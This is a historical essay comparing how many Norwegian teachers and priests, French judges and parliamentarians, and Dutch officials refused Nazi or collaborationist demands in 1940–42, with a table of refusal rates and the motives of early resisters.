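On 24 February 1942 the bishops resigned their state offices but remained clergymen. The government had just dismissed the dean of Trondheim cathedral, Arne Fjellbu, after he held a rival service to the one the NS had arranged for Quisling's installation, and the bishops also cited the youth service. "The spiritual functions entrusted to me at my ordination are still mine," each wrote to the minister, as translated in *Bishop's Resignation*, a newspaper report from London in early March. The deans of the dioceses then refused to act as the bishops' deputies.

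Berggrav and his colleagues next wrote a declaration, *Kirkens Grunn* ("The Foundation of the Church"). In a section on the upbringing of children, they wrote that the church would fail in its duty if it looked on calmly while a secular authority organised moral education without regard to Christian belief. They added that nobody should press parents or teachers to hand children over to people who wanted to "revolutionise their minds". Priests read the declaration to their congregations on Easter Sunday, 5 April, and resigned from the state's service, as the bishops had done.

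Luther Classical College's *Eighty Easters Ago*, written for an American church audience, says 93 per cent of the clergy resigned. Time magazine's *Defiance in Norway*, from that spring, reported that nearly 11,000 clergymen resigned and about 40 stayed. The Church of Norway had fewer than a thousand priests, so 11,000 cannot be right. It may be a misprint or a confusion with the teachers' letters. If 93 per cent resigned, about 60 priests kept their posts.

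A priest who resigned stopped doing the state's paperwork and drawing its salary, but went on preaching and visiting parishioners. They supported him, and few would attend the services of an NS replacement. When the government replaced the elected parish councils with appointed three-member councils, the old councils carried on (Austad 2022, *Menighetsrådenes betydning under okkupasjonen 1940-1945*). Quisling's police arrested Berggrav just after Easter. According to *God, Church, and Country*, an essay from the American Lutheran church ELCA, he came close to execution and then spent three years in isolation. Most of the clergy were treated less harshly. Conway (2014), in *Review of Arne Hassing, Church Resistance to Nazism in Norway, 1940-1945*, reports Hassing's finding that Terboven wanted to avoid an open fight with the church.

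### Weighing the explanations

Norwegian policemen, civil servants and teachers had the same news from the war and mostly belonged to the same church, but they behaved very differently. By January 1941, 30 per cent of policemen had joined the NS. A survey after the war found that only 3.5 per cent of the ministries' pre-war staff ever joined. Party membership is not quite the same as submitting to a demand, but the gap is large, and neither the war outlook nor Lutheran belief can explain it.

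Professional duty could lead people to obey as well as to refuse. Police leaders had long taught their men to carry out any lawful government's orders regardless of their own views, and official instructions told junior officers not to judge whether an order was legal. Civil servants prized political neutrality, which for many was a reason to stay out of Quisling's party. Teachers were perhaps the profession least likely to agree to Quisling's demands. They had helped to build an independent, democratic Norway in the nineteenth century, and many had sat in parliament. They thought that forming children's minds was their own business, and Quisling was asking for control over it, which they were least willing to give.

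Refusal depended on more than a profession's values. In December 1940 Christian Rynning-Tønnesen, the police chief of Kristiansand on the south coast, resigned rather than cooperate with the NS storm troopers, and 61 of his 64 men followed him. The authorities removed him, and his men went back to work. They had the same training as other policemen and differed mainly in having a chief who was willing to go first. No national organisation spread their example, and in some towns the whole force joined the party. The case suggests that, with leadership and organisation, even members of the most compliant profession could have refused together, at least for a few days and while the risks were still small.

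Teachers and clergy each had a national leadership that members trusted, a means of reaching nearly everyone in the profession, and a text to sign or read aloud. Within each profession, members also acted on the same day. People who will not act until others do can act safely if everyone moves at once, and Holmboe thought it essential for each teacher to feel sure "that others will do it too". The teachers' numbers also protected them, because the government could not run the schools without them. In Finnmark, in the far north, Sæther had to tell his new county leader to recruit local officials from people merely sympathetic to the NS if he could not find party members, according to a letter in *Articles about Sami school history*.

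Hetland and colleagues give more weight to the occupier. The incompetent and unpopular NS ran the schools, whereas the SS supervised the police from the start. Many Nazi leaders also regarded Norwegians as racial equals whom they hoped to win over. The Germans arrested about 8 per cent of teachers, close to the tenth of the police force that they arrested in August 1943 to frighten the rest. But they arrested the teachers after the profession had organised and sent its letters, and they shot none of the prisoners. The Times reported in August 1942 that the German army wanted the teachers released because it feared unrest if the Allies invaded (reprinted in the Nelson Evening Mail's *Allowed to Resume Work*, 1942).

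German restraint helps to explain why the teachers held out and won, but not why they posted their letters, since they did not know in advance that the Germans would be restrained. Holmboe was unsure what the men at Jørstadmoen would have done if the treatment had lasted two or three more days, or if the Germans had shot ten of them. Organisers had less protection than ordinary members. Høigård was caught while escaping to Sweden in the autumn of 1943. After brutal interrogation, he threw himself from a window at the Gestapo's Oslo headquarters, probably to avoid betraying anyone.

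Holmboe told Sharp that the teachers would never have succeeded without feeling strongly that someone outside was fighting for them. He contrasted them with German teachers who opposed Hitler and had nobody. But he did not say that the teachers expected to win. In early 1942, according to Austad, Terboven and Quisling still believed that Germany would. The best evidence that Norwegian teachers would refuse without a favourable outlook in the war remains the loyalty declaration of November 1940. It tested them less than the union did, because the penalties were unclear and the repression was still mild, and nobody knows how many refused.

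The effects of faith and organisation on the refusal are hard to separate. Høigård and another leading organiser, Kåre Norum, were committed Christians, and the underground teachers' leaders said they refused partly because Christianity and Nazism were incompatible. Most of the teachers' other reasons were secular: democracy, the independence of their profession and the freedom of the young. Lutheran belief alone does not explain the refusal, since many German Lutherans drew the opposite conclusion from the same texts. Berggrav's interpretation of those texts gave conscientious clergy, as state officials, a religious reason to break with the state, and the church could spread his interpretation to almost every parish.

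### Why they did less for the Jews

Norway had about 2,100 Jews. Norwegian police began arresting the men on 26 October 1942 and the women and children a month later. On 26 November, six days after Holmboe came home from Kirkenes to flowers and letters of congratulation, the ship *Donau* left Oslo with more than 500 Jews, most of whom the Germans murdered at Auschwitz.

The church leaders did protest to Quisling in a November letter, supported by the theological faculties and several free churches. Priests read it to their congregations in December, after the *Donau* had sailed. Conway, summarising Hassing, calls the church's stand "somewhat unheroic" and says it made no timely protest on humanitarian grounds. The teachers organised nothing comparable to their February letters.

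Quisling needed teachers and priests for the youth service, so they could defeat it by refusing. They had less power to stop the deportation of the Jews, partly because the Germans didn't need their help with it. The Germans needed policemen, clerks and drivers, and the SS controlled the police more closely than any other public service. The police had also organised the least. By autumn the government had locked up Berggrav, the church's most able organiser, and the arrests of Jews came too quickly for a campaign of letters, which takes weeks to prepare.

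Lack of time is only a partial excuse, however, because the authorities had begun registering Jews and stamping their identity papers early in 1942, when the teachers and clergy were at their best organised, and neither profession made an issue of it. *Disentangling Synonyms*, a student journal article, argues that Norwegian resistance was mainly a defence against Nazi control of Norwegian institutions, and that opposing antisemitism was a separate cause with fewer supporters. The events of 1942 fit this view. The teachers defended their classrooms, and the bishops argued from the promises parents made at their children's baptisms. Berggrav's general principle, that a Christian must disobey a state that tramples on basic justice, applied at least as strongly to the persecution of the Jews, but few people had organised around it on their behalf.

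Some individual policemen warned Jews that they were about to be arrested, but most carried out their orders. Other Norwegians helped over half of the country's Jews to reach Sweden or hide. In August 1943, nine months after the *Donau* sailed, resistance members in the police asked the movement's leaders whether opponents of the NS should now leave the force. The leaders told them to stay where they could be useful, accepting that they would have to carry out illegitimate orders "up to a certain degree".

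## What share of people refused?

About four in five Norwegian teachers and nine in ten priests defied Quisling in 1942, but historians' estimates of the share of Europeans who resisted are far lower. In 1986 the historian François Bédarida estimated that 1 to 3 per cent of Europe's population had belonged to resistance organisations. In 2013 Olivier Wieviorka estimated that 300,000 to 500,000 people, about 1 per cent of the French population, had taken part in the French Resistance over the whole war. The British historian Robert Gildea sets out both estimates and the dispute about them in *Les Inconnus de la Resistance*.

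### What the estimates count

Bédarida counted people as resisters if their activity was secret, voluntary and organised, and if they meant to fight the domination of their country by a Nazi or fascist regime or its allies. This definition excludes the Norwegian teachers, because they signed their letters, but includes the people who passed the text around in matchboxes. Bédarida accepted that many more people supported the organised resisters, and he borrowed Mao Zedong's image of the population as the water in which the resisters swam.

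François Marcot, who edited the standard French dictionary of the Resistance, argued against Wieviorka that the Resistance was a broad movement in French society as well as a set of organisations. This wider definition also includes people who delivered leaflets, joined a patriotic demonstration or hid a fugitive for a night. It is probably truer to how resistance worked, but it makes resisters much harder to count, since hardly anyone kept a list of such people.

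Helpers of Allied servicemen are an exception. Soldiers and airmen who got home told British and later American officers which people had sheltered them. According to Andrieu, the Allies recognised some 34,000 helpers in France after the war. Adding all of them to Wieviorka's total would raise it by about a tenth at most. The choice of definition matters more locally. In the Saint-Efflam affair in Brittany, a German court convicted 13 people of helping three airmen and charged only one of them, a priest in an organised network, with spying. A strict count might include one or two of the 13, while Andrieu would include them all.

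Bakker (2020) estimates in *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend* that tens of thousands of people in the Netherlands, and possibly more than 100,000, helped Jews to hide. The Netherlands had about nine million inhabitants, so the higher figure alone would put the country within Bédarida's range. All these percentages are shares of the whole population, including children. As a share of adults, Wieviorka's 1 per cent would be closer to 1.5.

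### How many in 1940 and 1941?

The whole-war totals include everyone who joined in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was losing and many young men were trying to escape forced labour. Bakker reports that more than 350,000 Dutchmen went into hiding for that reason later in the occupation.

The early groups left few membership lists, so only a rough upper limit is possible for 1940–41. The Musée de l'Homme network probably involved a few hundred people. If occupied and unoccupied France had a hundred networks of 300 people by the spring of 1941, which is probably too many, 30,000 people would have belonged to one. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the population, or at most about a tenth of Wieviorka's share for the whole war. This estimate leaves out de Gaulle's followers, most of whom were in Britain or the colonies.

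A refusal rate can be more precise, because it compares the people who refused a particular demand with everyone who faced it. But it measures only refusal, which is narrower than resistance, and the two can differ greatly, as they did among French judges.

### The vote of July 1940 and the judges' oath

On 10 July 1940 the French parliament met at Vichy and voted on whether to give Pétain full powers. *La magistrature française sous le Régime de Vichy et l'Epuration* (Jean 2024), a lecture on the history of the judiciary, records 569 votes in favour and 80 against. The 80 were 12 per cent of those who voted for or against, and a smaller share of the whole parliament, because other members abstained or were absent. The law set no penalty for voting no, but doing so meant opposing the most respected man in France.

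In August 1941 Vichy ordered every judge to swear loyalty to Pétain personally or leave the bench. On 2 September the 212 judges and prosecutors of the Paris court of first instance stood in turn as the clerk called their names and said "I swear it". When Paul Didier's turn came, he said loudly that he refused. After a silence, the clerk called the next name.

The court's president pressed Didier to change his mind, but he refused. The justice minister dismissed him two days later, and the police arrested him at home soon afterwards. According to *Paul Didier, le juge qui a dit publiquement non à Pétain* (Jean, 2022), Didier spent about three months in custody, most of it in the camp at Châteaubriant. There he watched 27 fellow prisoners sing the Marseillaise as they were taken away to be executed as hostages. Vichy released him in December because his health was failing, but kept him under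 house arrest for the rest of the occupation. No one in the legal world protested his treatment.

Didier's refusal gives a rate of 0.5 per cent for his own court. Jean found no other judge in France who refused. France and North Africa had 3,420 judges and prosecutors in 1940, and Vichy removed 294 of them before anyone had to swear the oath. One refusal among the remaining 3,100 or so is a rate of 0.03 per cent.

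Vichy had dismissed 77 of the 294 for being Jewish and the rest under laws aimed at Freemasons, people with foreign fathers and anyone the government wanted to remove. Many of them would have had good reason to refuse. But even if all 294 had stayed and refused alongside Didier, the refusal rate would have been under 9 per cent.

The oath was also a poor test of who opposed Vichy. At least three active resisters in Didier's court, René Parodi, Maurice Rolland and Max Gibert, swore it. Gibert explained in his memoirs that they thought the oath was a trap to expose hostile judges so that Vichy could replace them with more reliable ones. Everyone they consulted in the resistance told them to stay where they could be useful. Gibert murmured the oath. Parodi died under Gestapo torture in Fresnes prison five months after taking it.

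### The "Aryan declaration"

Bakker writes that fewer than ten of more than 200,000 Dutch officials refused to sign the form they received in October 1940 asking whether they were Jewish. Everyone in public employment received it, including unpaid trainee teachers. Non-Jews filled in form A, and Jews filled in form B, which also asked for details of their parents and grandparents. The returned forms identified 2,535 Jews in public employment, according to *Ariërverklaring overheidspersoneel*, an entry in a Dutch digital chronicle, and the authorities then removed them from their posts.

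Bakker's number looks slightly too low. *Ondergang* (Presser, 1965), a history of the destruction of the Dutch Jews, mentions a Christian school in The Hague where the teachers refused together, and says the Amsterdam Lyceum never handed in its forms. Presser had himself lost a teaching post as a Jew. The two staffs must have totalled more than ten people. Bakker may have left them out because they did not work directly for the state. Even 100 refusals, though, would have been only 0.05 per cent.

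Most people could sign form A truthfully, and signing seemed to require very little of them. One Christian teachers' organisation told members who wanted advice that they stated their religion in the census every ten years anyway. A senior official at the finance ministry recalled that a Jewish colleague had begged him to sign, because refusing would only make things harder for the Jews. Presser also quotes a note whose writer complained at the time that nobody in authority had told people not to sign. Ben Telders, a professor of international law at Leiden, had appealed to the Supreme Court to take a stand on principle, but it did not.

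At Leiden some professors wanted to refuse and others preferred to sign under protest. The refusers agreed to hold out only if at least 25 of them remained, since they thought a divided faculty would make no impression. Only 18 remained, so they signed, and 60 professors in all put their names to a protest that Telders had written. The law professor Rudolph Cleveringa later admitted that this reasoning was naive and wrong. A count of signatures shows no refusals at Leiden, although 18 professors would have refused if seven more had joined them.

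That same month, about half of Dutch professors, or somewhat fewer, signed a petition to Seyss-Inquart against the ban on appointing and promoting Jews. Its organisers had promised to send it only if a large number of professors agreed. Most of those who signed evidently still complied with the next order.

### The rates compared

The table lists these cases with the earlier ones from Britain and Norway. It also includes the Amsterdam strike of February 1941, for which Bakker gives counts of city employees from the researchers Friso Roest and Jos Scheren. Each striker had to decide whether to turn up for work, though none was answering a written demand. Several denominators are approximate.

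| People and demand | Date | Refused | Faced the demand | Rate | Cost of refusing | Could they act together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch officials: declare whether Jewish | October 1940 | Fewer than 10, perhaps several dozen | Over 200,000 | Under 0.05% | Unclear at the time | Hardly; individual forms and no call to refuse |
| French judges: swear loyalty to Pétain | September 1941 | 1 | About 3,100 | 0.03% | Dismissal; Didier was also interned | In one room, but called by name; resisters chose to swear |
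| French residents in Britain: no demand, but a call to join de Gaulle | Summer 1940 | About 300 | About 12,000 | 2.5% | Vichy's punishment; possible separation from family | Mostly alone |
| French soldiers in Britain: go home or join de Gaulle | Summer 1940 | About 2,000 | About 45,000 | About 4%, at most 16% | Separation from family; treason in Vichy's eyes | In camps, often under officers loyal to Pétain |
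| Amsterdam city officials: come to work during the strike | 25 February 1941 | 759 | About 10,500 | 7% | Unclear beforehand; the Germans used force | Yes, but their superiors were against it |
| French parliament: give Pétain full powers | 10 July 1940 | 80 | 649 who voted | 12% | No legal penalty | Yes |
| Amsterdam city workmen: come to work during the strike | 25 February 1941 | 3,592 | About 9,100 | 39% | Unclear beforehand; the Germans used force | Yes, in full view of each other |
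| Norwegian teachers: belong to Quisling's union | February 1942 | About 11,000 | About 14,000 | 79% | Loss of pay; arrest and forced labour for some | Yes, with an agreed text and date |
| Norwegian priests: keep serving Quisling's state | Easter 1942 | About 800 | About 860 | 93% | Loss of salary; arrest for leaders | Yes, with an agreed text and date |

An average of these rates would be meaningless. The two rows on French people in Britain measure how many volunteered to fight, a much bigger step than refusing to sign something. Historians remember most of the other cases because they turned out unusually well or unusually badly. A case in which half of a profession quietly ignored an ordinary demand is less likely to have been recorded.

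### What can explain the differences?

The state of the war does not explain the order of the rows. The highest rates are from 1942, when a German defeat looked possible, but both come from the same Norwegian campaign, so they are closer to one case than two. When parliament voted, at one of the darkest moments of the war, 80 members refused. Only one judge refused the oath, although the judges swore it after Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and gained a second major enemy. In August 1942, according to Bakker, only one member of Amsterdam's police force of 2,400, an inspector, openly refused an order to fetch Jews from their homes.

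The strike is the best comparison in the table, because one employer's staff faced the same choice on the same day, with the same news from the front. The workmen, including the tram drivers, stopped work at more than five times the rate of the office staff. Their managers opposed the strike. In the city's central administration, which included the population register, only one person stopped work, a contract worker whose name is unknown. The register was then recording Amsterdam's 80,000 Jews, and the strike did not interrupt that work.

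What people stood to lose explains less about who refused than one might expect. Nine in ten of the priests resigned, although they gave up their salaries by doing so. Members of parliament risked no legal punishment, yet seven in eight of those who voted supported Pétain. However, the column on cost mostly records what happened afterwards, and people had to act on what they feared would happen. The Dutch officials may well have imagined worse penalties for leaving a form blank than the Germans would have imposed.

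Joint action fits the pattern better. Every rate above 12 per cent comes from a group that acted together, and in Norway the organisers had also settled the wording and the day in advance. Being in the same place was not enough. The judges stood in one courtroom, but each had to answer alone, and the only colleagues with a plan had decided to swear the oath. The cause may also run the other way, because people who already want to refuse find it easier to organise. The Leiden professors are useful here because their willingness is on record separately from what they did. They held back because of the count of 25.

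A later case from Utrecht shows how quickly the share of people refusing can change. In February 1943 six policemen told their chief that they would not arrest Jews. The next morning he required everyone on the force who objected to say so by noon, and about 180 did. He then called a meeting and persuaded all but fifteen to drop their objections, though neither the order nor the war news had changed. Most of the fifteen went straight into hiding.

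What people were asked to do also matters, though the table can show this only crudely. Quisling wanted teachers to help indoctrinate children day after day, while judges taking the oath had only to say a few words. The judge and writer known as Casamayor, a resister who swore the oath when he joined the bench in 1942, argued in 1970 that it had no binding force and that most judges had faced a choice between signing and leaving. That is partly an excuse, since judges who had sworn went on to apply Vichy's laws, but it helps explain why so few refused the oath. In 1880, by contrast, nearly 500 Catholic judges and prosecutors resigned rather than enforce decrees expelling religious orders. The French judiciary could refuse in large numbers when a demand offended a belief that many of its members shared, although those who resigned in 1880 did not face internment.

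The table also doesn't show how many of those who complied were willing to resist in other ways. Parodi counts as compliant because he took the oath, and so would a Dutch registry clerk who signed form A and later stole identity cards. The rates measure only open refusal, which people working against the occupier in secret had a strong reason to avoid.

### Why later claims cannot serve as counts

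People's own accounts after the war give much larger numbers, but nobody can tell how many of the claims are true. Recognition as a resister brought honour and access to services, and it mattered politically. The French Communist Party claimed that the Germans or Vichy had shot 75,000 of its members, but Gildea notes that the real number was far lower. Official lists can also undercount resisters, because the authorities rejected many communists' applications on the grounds that they had fought for communism and not for France.

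Gildea studied the communist newspaper *L'Humanité*'s appeal to its readers in May 1984 for memories of the Resistance. The paper received 409 testimonies and published 348. The party was losing votes and wanted to show that it had been the first to resist, which was awkward because Stalin had been Hitler's partner until June 1941. The editors therefore valued stories from before that date, and 20 of the published letters were about communist resistance in 1939–41. One contributor, René Roy, forwarded a woman's letter about her son, who was arrested in September 1940 for spreading communist propaganda and later executed. In an unprinted covering letter, Roy wrote that her account would demolish the lie that communists had begun resisting only at the end of 1941. The newspaper also cut letters, printing a former Cévennes commander's account of an attack on a prison but not his thanks to two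 peasants who had shared their food with his men.

Even so, 59 per cent of the published letters described everyday acts such as sheltering fugitives, passing on leaflets or working slowly for the Germans. The letters are good evidence of what people did, and they support Marcot's broader picture. They cannot show how common such acts were, because they came from readers of one party's paper who chose to reply, and people who had done nothing had no reason to write.

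Historians depended on similar testimony for decades. Douzou's *A Perilous History* (2019) describes how two official committees gathered more than 2,000 accounts from resisters, mostly between 1945 and 1947, and how for at least thirty years historians of the Resistance tended to be former resisters. Later accounts could also make an isolated act look collective. After the war, French lawyers told a story in which the resisters on the bench had agreed that one man should refuse the oath to protect the others. A senior prosecutor repeated it in a 1961 speech in Didier's honour. He had told Didier's son that he did not want to embarrass serving judges who had sworn the oath. But Didier had not told even his wife what he was going to do, and Gibert confirmed that the resisters in the court did not know beforehand.

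Documents from the time have the opposite fault, because they mostly record obedience. NL Times' *Amsterdam officials followed Nazi orders but to what extent is unclear* reports the view of Jeroen Kemperman, of the Dutch institute for war studies, that the city's officials carried out almost every German request but that it is hard to tell from official archives how much they resisted. An official who deliberately lost a file, for example, was unlikely to record it.

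## What reasons did the early resisters give?

Most people who refused an oath or joined a strike in 1940 and 1941 never recorded why. A few did at the time, in letters home, notebooks, speeches and illegal newspapers, and many more explained themselves after Germany had lost. Most gave more than one reason, and nearly every reason they gave also led other people to support Pétain or to wait.

### Patriotism and military honour

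Honoré d'Estienne d'Orves, a naval lieutenant from a Catholic and royalist family, was serving at Alexandria under Admiral Godfroy when France signed the armistice. Godfroy stayed loyal to Pétain's government because he thought it was the lawful one. D'Estienne d'Orves had the same training and a similar idea of duty, but in July 1940 he left the squadron, made his way to London and joined de Gaulle's intelligence staff. In December he landed in Brittany to run a spy network. His radio operator soon betrayed him, and the Germans shot him on 29 August 1941. In a farewell letter he asked his family not to hate anyone on his account, since everyone had done his duty to his own country.

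Joseph de Ferrières de Sauveboeuf, a 22-year-old non-commissioned officer in the mountain infantry, reached England in June 1940 after fighting in Norway. He was one of 50 men out of 2,000 who stayed. *1940 De Gaulle et ses Compagnons* (Broche and Génin-Jacquey, 2020), a collection on de Gaulle's first followers, quotes the journal he wrote in March and April 1941. He wrote that he was fighting for himself and so that France should live, as his father and grandfather had done. Death mattered little to him if his honour was safe. He could have kept to this reason even if he had been sure that Germany would win. He died of wounds in Italy in 1944.

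Patriotism led Henry Frenay, a career army captain, to resist while he still trusted Pétain. According to the Musée de la Résistance en ligne's *Henri Frenay*, he escaped from the Germans, joined the garrison at Marseille and wrote a manifesto calling for armed struggle as early as 15 August 1940. In December the army posted him to its intelligence staff at Vichy, where he used his job to draft his first propaganda bulletins. In early 1941 he left the army to work underground.

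In *La Résistance française face à l'hypothèque Vichy*, Peschanski and Douzou (1996) examined the bulletins and newspapers that Frenay and his colleague Berty Albrecht produced. Most of the bulletins covered war news and Germany's plundering of the French economy. One from March 1941 included the complaint that de Gaulle had spent his time criticising France and that his remarks about Pétain had been painful to hear. In June, readers of Frenay's paper *Les Petites Ailes* were assured that the government's real position was better than its public silence suggested.

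Frenay's tone changed in September 1941, when he rejected collaboration in *Vérités*, the successor to *Les Petites Ailes*, on the grounds that "one does not play with a cheat". The same issue referred to the recent execution of d'Estienne d'Orves without naming him. Vichy had been treating everyone who acted against the Germans as a communist, and *Vérités* remarked that this was hard to do with a naval lieutenant. It also welcomed the law creating a new Vichy court, because the court could try people without first calling them communists. Combat, the movement Frenay formed by merging his group with another, did not declare for de Gaulle or condemn Pétain's policies until March 1942, according to Chemins de mémoire's *Henry Frenay*.

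Frenay's early trust in Pétain was common. Peschanski and Douzou find that most of the first resistance groups admired the marshal and blamed his ministers. General Gabriel Cochet, who circulated a call to resist in September 1940, named a single enemy, "the Boche", and those who helped him. After Pétain agreed in October to collaborate with Hitler, Cochet thought France would very likely gain by it, and wrote that all French people would approve if it did. Most French patriots trusted Pétain and so left matters to him.

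### Moral outrage in Leiden and Amsterdam

Rudolph Cleveringa, dean of the law faculty at Leiden, was livid when the university's staff had to fill in the "Aryan declaration" in October 1940, according to Leiden University's *Leiden Classics* (2013). But he signed it, as the other professors did. On the morning of 26 November his former teacher Eduard Meijers, one of the country's greatest legal scholars, received a letter dismissing him as a non-Aryan. Cleveringa went to the hall where Meijers was due to lecture and read the letter aloud.

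In *Protest address by Professor Cleveringa*, Cleveringa (1940) then told the students that he would talk about Meijers instead of describing his own feelings. He spent most of the speech on Meijers's work, whose titles alone had filled 69 printed pages by 1935, and admitted only near the end that his feelings threatened to spill out "like molten lava". He then argued that dismissing Meijers was unjust. The Dutch constitution opened public office to every citizen whatever his religion, the Hague rules required the Germans to honour it unless absolutely prevented, and nothing prevented them from leaving Meijers in his post.

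Cleveringa did not predict who would win the war, and his reasons did not depend on the outcome. He said that they would wait, trust and hope for Meijers's return. He advised the students not to resist, strongly urging them to avoid "futile foolishness" and telling them they had no option but to bow to superior force. He also gave the dates when he and two colleagues would take over the lectures.

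The students went on strike, which Cleveringa had "by no means encouraged", according to Leiden University's *Rudolph Cleveringa*. The Germans closed the university and kept him in prison until the summer of 1941. Students passed round copies of his speech, and NL Times' *Nazi protest speech called Best in Netherlands* (2015) reports that it came to be considered one of the first illegal pamphlets. Other Leiden professors also protested. Barge, an anatomist, attacked Nazi racial theory, and the theologian Van Holk followed his protest with a lecture on the Jewish philosopher Spinoza, according to Leiden University Fund's *History*.

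Cleveringa had been just as angry in October, when he signed. In November the victim was his own teacher, and he could protest without waiting to see whether enough colleagues would join him.

In Amsterdam, anger at the persecution of Jews moved far more people to act. On 22 and 23 February 1941, German police seized more than 400 Jewish men in and around the old Jewish quarter and treated them brutally in front of passers-by. The communists' strike leaflet called on workers to protest against the persecution, demand the men's release and show solidarity with Jewish workers. The strike began on 25 February and spread to nearby towns. The Germans ended it by force the next day, killing nine people, and on 13 March they shot three men for their part in it, alongside the 15 Geuzen.

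The leaflet is good evidence of what the organisers thought would move people, but very few of the strikers wrote down their own reasons at the time. Some had other grievances. Shipyard workers in Amsterdam had struck earlier that month to stop the Germans sending some of them to work in the Reich. Once the trams stopped running, others may have stayed out because everyone else had. But the strike came within two days of the round-ups, so most strikers were probably reacting to them.

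French resisters mentioned the persecution of the Jews less consistently. Jean Gemähling, a chemist who helped the American journalist Varian Fry get endangered artists out of Marseille, said it had convinced him to resist (quoted in Broche and Génin-Jacquey). But Lazare Pytkowicz, who came from a Jewish family and was 12 in 1940, said antisemitism had not been his main reason.

### Religious conviction

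On 23 June 1940 the pastors André Trocmé and Édouard Theis told their Protestant congregation at Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, a village in the hills of the southern zone, that Christians had a duty to answer violence against their consciences with "the weapons of the Spirit". The pastors expected the authorities to demand things the Gospel forbade, and said they would refuse without fear, pride or hatred. Trocmé was a pacifist and was not asking anyone to help defeat Germany. His reason, like Bishop Berggrav's argument in Norway about a lawless state, would have applied just as well under a permanent occupation. From the following winter, people in the village and the surrounding countryside took in refugees, many of them Jews, and later hid them from the police.

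In November 1941 Pierre Chaillet, a Jesuit priest in Lyon, secretly published the first of the *Cahiers du Témoignage chrétien* ("Notebooks of Christian Witness"). Gaston Fessard, another Jesuit, wrote it and titled it *France, prends garde de perdre ton âme* ("France, take care not to lose your soul"). He argued that Christians could not treat collaboration as ordinary politics, because Nazism was hostile to their faith and would gradually corrupt those who cooperated with it. Anyone who believed this had more to fear as a German victory became more likely. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of H. R. Kedward's study of the early resistance in the southern zone, the *Cahiers* contained the most persuasive attacks on Vichy's racism.

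Other Catholics in the same city drew the opposite conclusion. Cardinal Gerlier, the archbishop of Lyon, declared in November 1940 that Pétain was France and France was Pétain. Many believers welcomed a government that praised the family and favoured church schools after decades of secular republican rule, and their religious reasons for supporting it could be as sincere as those of the resisters.

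### Earlier anti-fascism

Jacques Baumel, an army medical officer of 22, had treated Spanish republicans in 1938. He later said that this had shown him what "triumphant fascism" was, and that he felt no honourable compromise with Hitler was possible. After the armistice he tried to reach London but failed. Henri Rol-Tanguy, a union official in the Paris metal industry, had fought for the Spanish Republic. In August 1940 he became one of the leaders of secret workers' committees, and after a wave of arrests that autumn he went completely underground.

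Foreigners who had fled Hitler, Mussolini or Franco had often been fighting fascism for years, as had some of the Musée de l'Homme circle. In *Hidden from View*, a thesis on foreigners in the French resistance, Finnemore (2013) argues that the decisive moment for many of them came in 1939, when thousands volunteered for the French army. After the defeat, men from their disbanded units became the starting point for resistance. The Main-d'œuvre immigrée, a communist organisation for immigrant workers, brought in others.

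The French Foreign Legion recruited many such exiles. Broche and Génin-Jacquey report that, of 1,619 legionnaires who reached England in June 1940, 900 chose to go on fighting. That is 56 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the 2,000 men Ferrières mentioned, who had also come back from Norway. Exiles had less reason to return to France, because it was not their home and Spanish republicans or German refugees might well face arrest there. But the legionnaires' commander, Raoul Magrin-Vernerey, also stayed, and his example may have influenced them as much as their politics did.

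Anti-fascists did not always resist. According to The New York Review of Books, many on the French left found in the late 1930s that their pacifism was stronger than their anti-fascism. Communists who followed their party's line opposed the war itself until June 1941. Kedward interviewed one resister, a communist engineer, whose comrades distrusted him because he had refused to endorse the Nazi-Soviet pact.

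### Refusing to accept defeat

On 17 June 1940, Edmond Michelet, a Catholic businessman with a large family, put a leaflet in letterboxes in Brive, in south-western France. Pétain made his armistice broadcast that day, and de Gaulle made his own broadcast the next. Michelet composed the leaflet from the words of Charles Péguy, a Catholic writer killed in 1914. In the line usually quoted from it, Péguy wrote that the man who does not surrender is in the right against the man who does. Broche and Génin-Jacquey call this an absolute rule.

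Michelet could follow Péguy's rule without estimating Germany's chances. This makes the rule a strong reason to resist, but it would also justify any pointless last stand. Michelet had other reasons too. The devotional biography *Le Serviteur de Dieu Edmond Michelet* says that he had worried about fascism since 1938 and recruited his first companions from two associations he had founded, one of them to spread Catholic social teaching. He later became a regional leader of Combat. The Germans arrested him in February 1943 and sent him to Dachau, where he remained until April 1945.

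Some soldiers in the colonies reacted similarly. Jean-Marie Corlu, a lieutenant commanding a nomad unit in Mauritania, wrote "Decision to leave" in his notebook on 20 June. In September he reached Chad to join de Gaulle, after riding a camel 700 kilometres in ten days. Jean Pompei, a pilot and former sub-prefect who had crossed from Syria to the British in Palestine, explained his choice to his parents in a letter of 7 October 1940. He could accept that a beaten France had laid down its arms to limit its losses. "But I am not beaten," he wrote, "I am alive". He also said he had unshakeable faith in the enemy's defeat. A Vichy court sentenced him to death.

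### How the motives mixed

René Génin, a French army major who had studied Nazi Germany, had most of these motives. On 13 June 1940, according to Broche and Génin-Jacquey, he wrote that France could not come to terms with a monster hostile to morality, civilisation and Christianity, and that "we may be forced to endure, we must not consent." He also predicted, much as de Gaulle did in a broadcast five days later, that if France did not capitulate, the war would go on at sea and in the air, with supplies from the French and British empires and no doubt from America. His belief in victory was not his only reason. In October he wrote that he would much rather die French than live German. He crossed the Sahara and travelled 600 kilometres down the Niger by canoe to join the Free French, and died fighting in Syria in June 1941.

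Raoul Béon, an army doctor in Dahomey (now Benin), wrote to his wife in France on 1 September 1940, after leaving to join de Gaulle. He was disgusted that the colonies had done nothing when they could have done everything. He also wanted to spare her and their two small daughters a life of hunger and cold under the Germans. The British were still fighting and some Frenchmen were with them, so he had gone too. He had wondered whether one more man could make any difference, but wrote that if everyone had let that doubt stop them, de Gaulle would not have got where he was. He asked his wife to tell the girls that their father was neither a deserter nor a rebel.

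Kedward's *Resistance in Vichy France* (1978) ends with profiles of eighteen resisters he had interviewed. They included a conservative landowner, an elderly "red priest", a young communist farmer and a socialist metalworker. Some had opposed the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, and others had supported it. Several had followed Charles Maurras, a monarchist writer who had warned against Germany all his life and then backed Pétain. They abandoned Maurras but still shared his hatred of Germany.

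Kedward found that many people came to their reasons for resisting gradually. Some reacted to the defeat, but others turned to resistance only after Vichy dismissed teachers, imprisoned pre-war leaders or persecuted Jews. Emmanuel Mounier, the editor of the Catholic journal *Esprit*, disliked the old parliamentary system and hoped for a time that some good might come of Pétain's "national revolution". In the summer of 1940 many people waited because they were looking for missing relatives, work and food, or because they thought that the war would soon end or pass France by.

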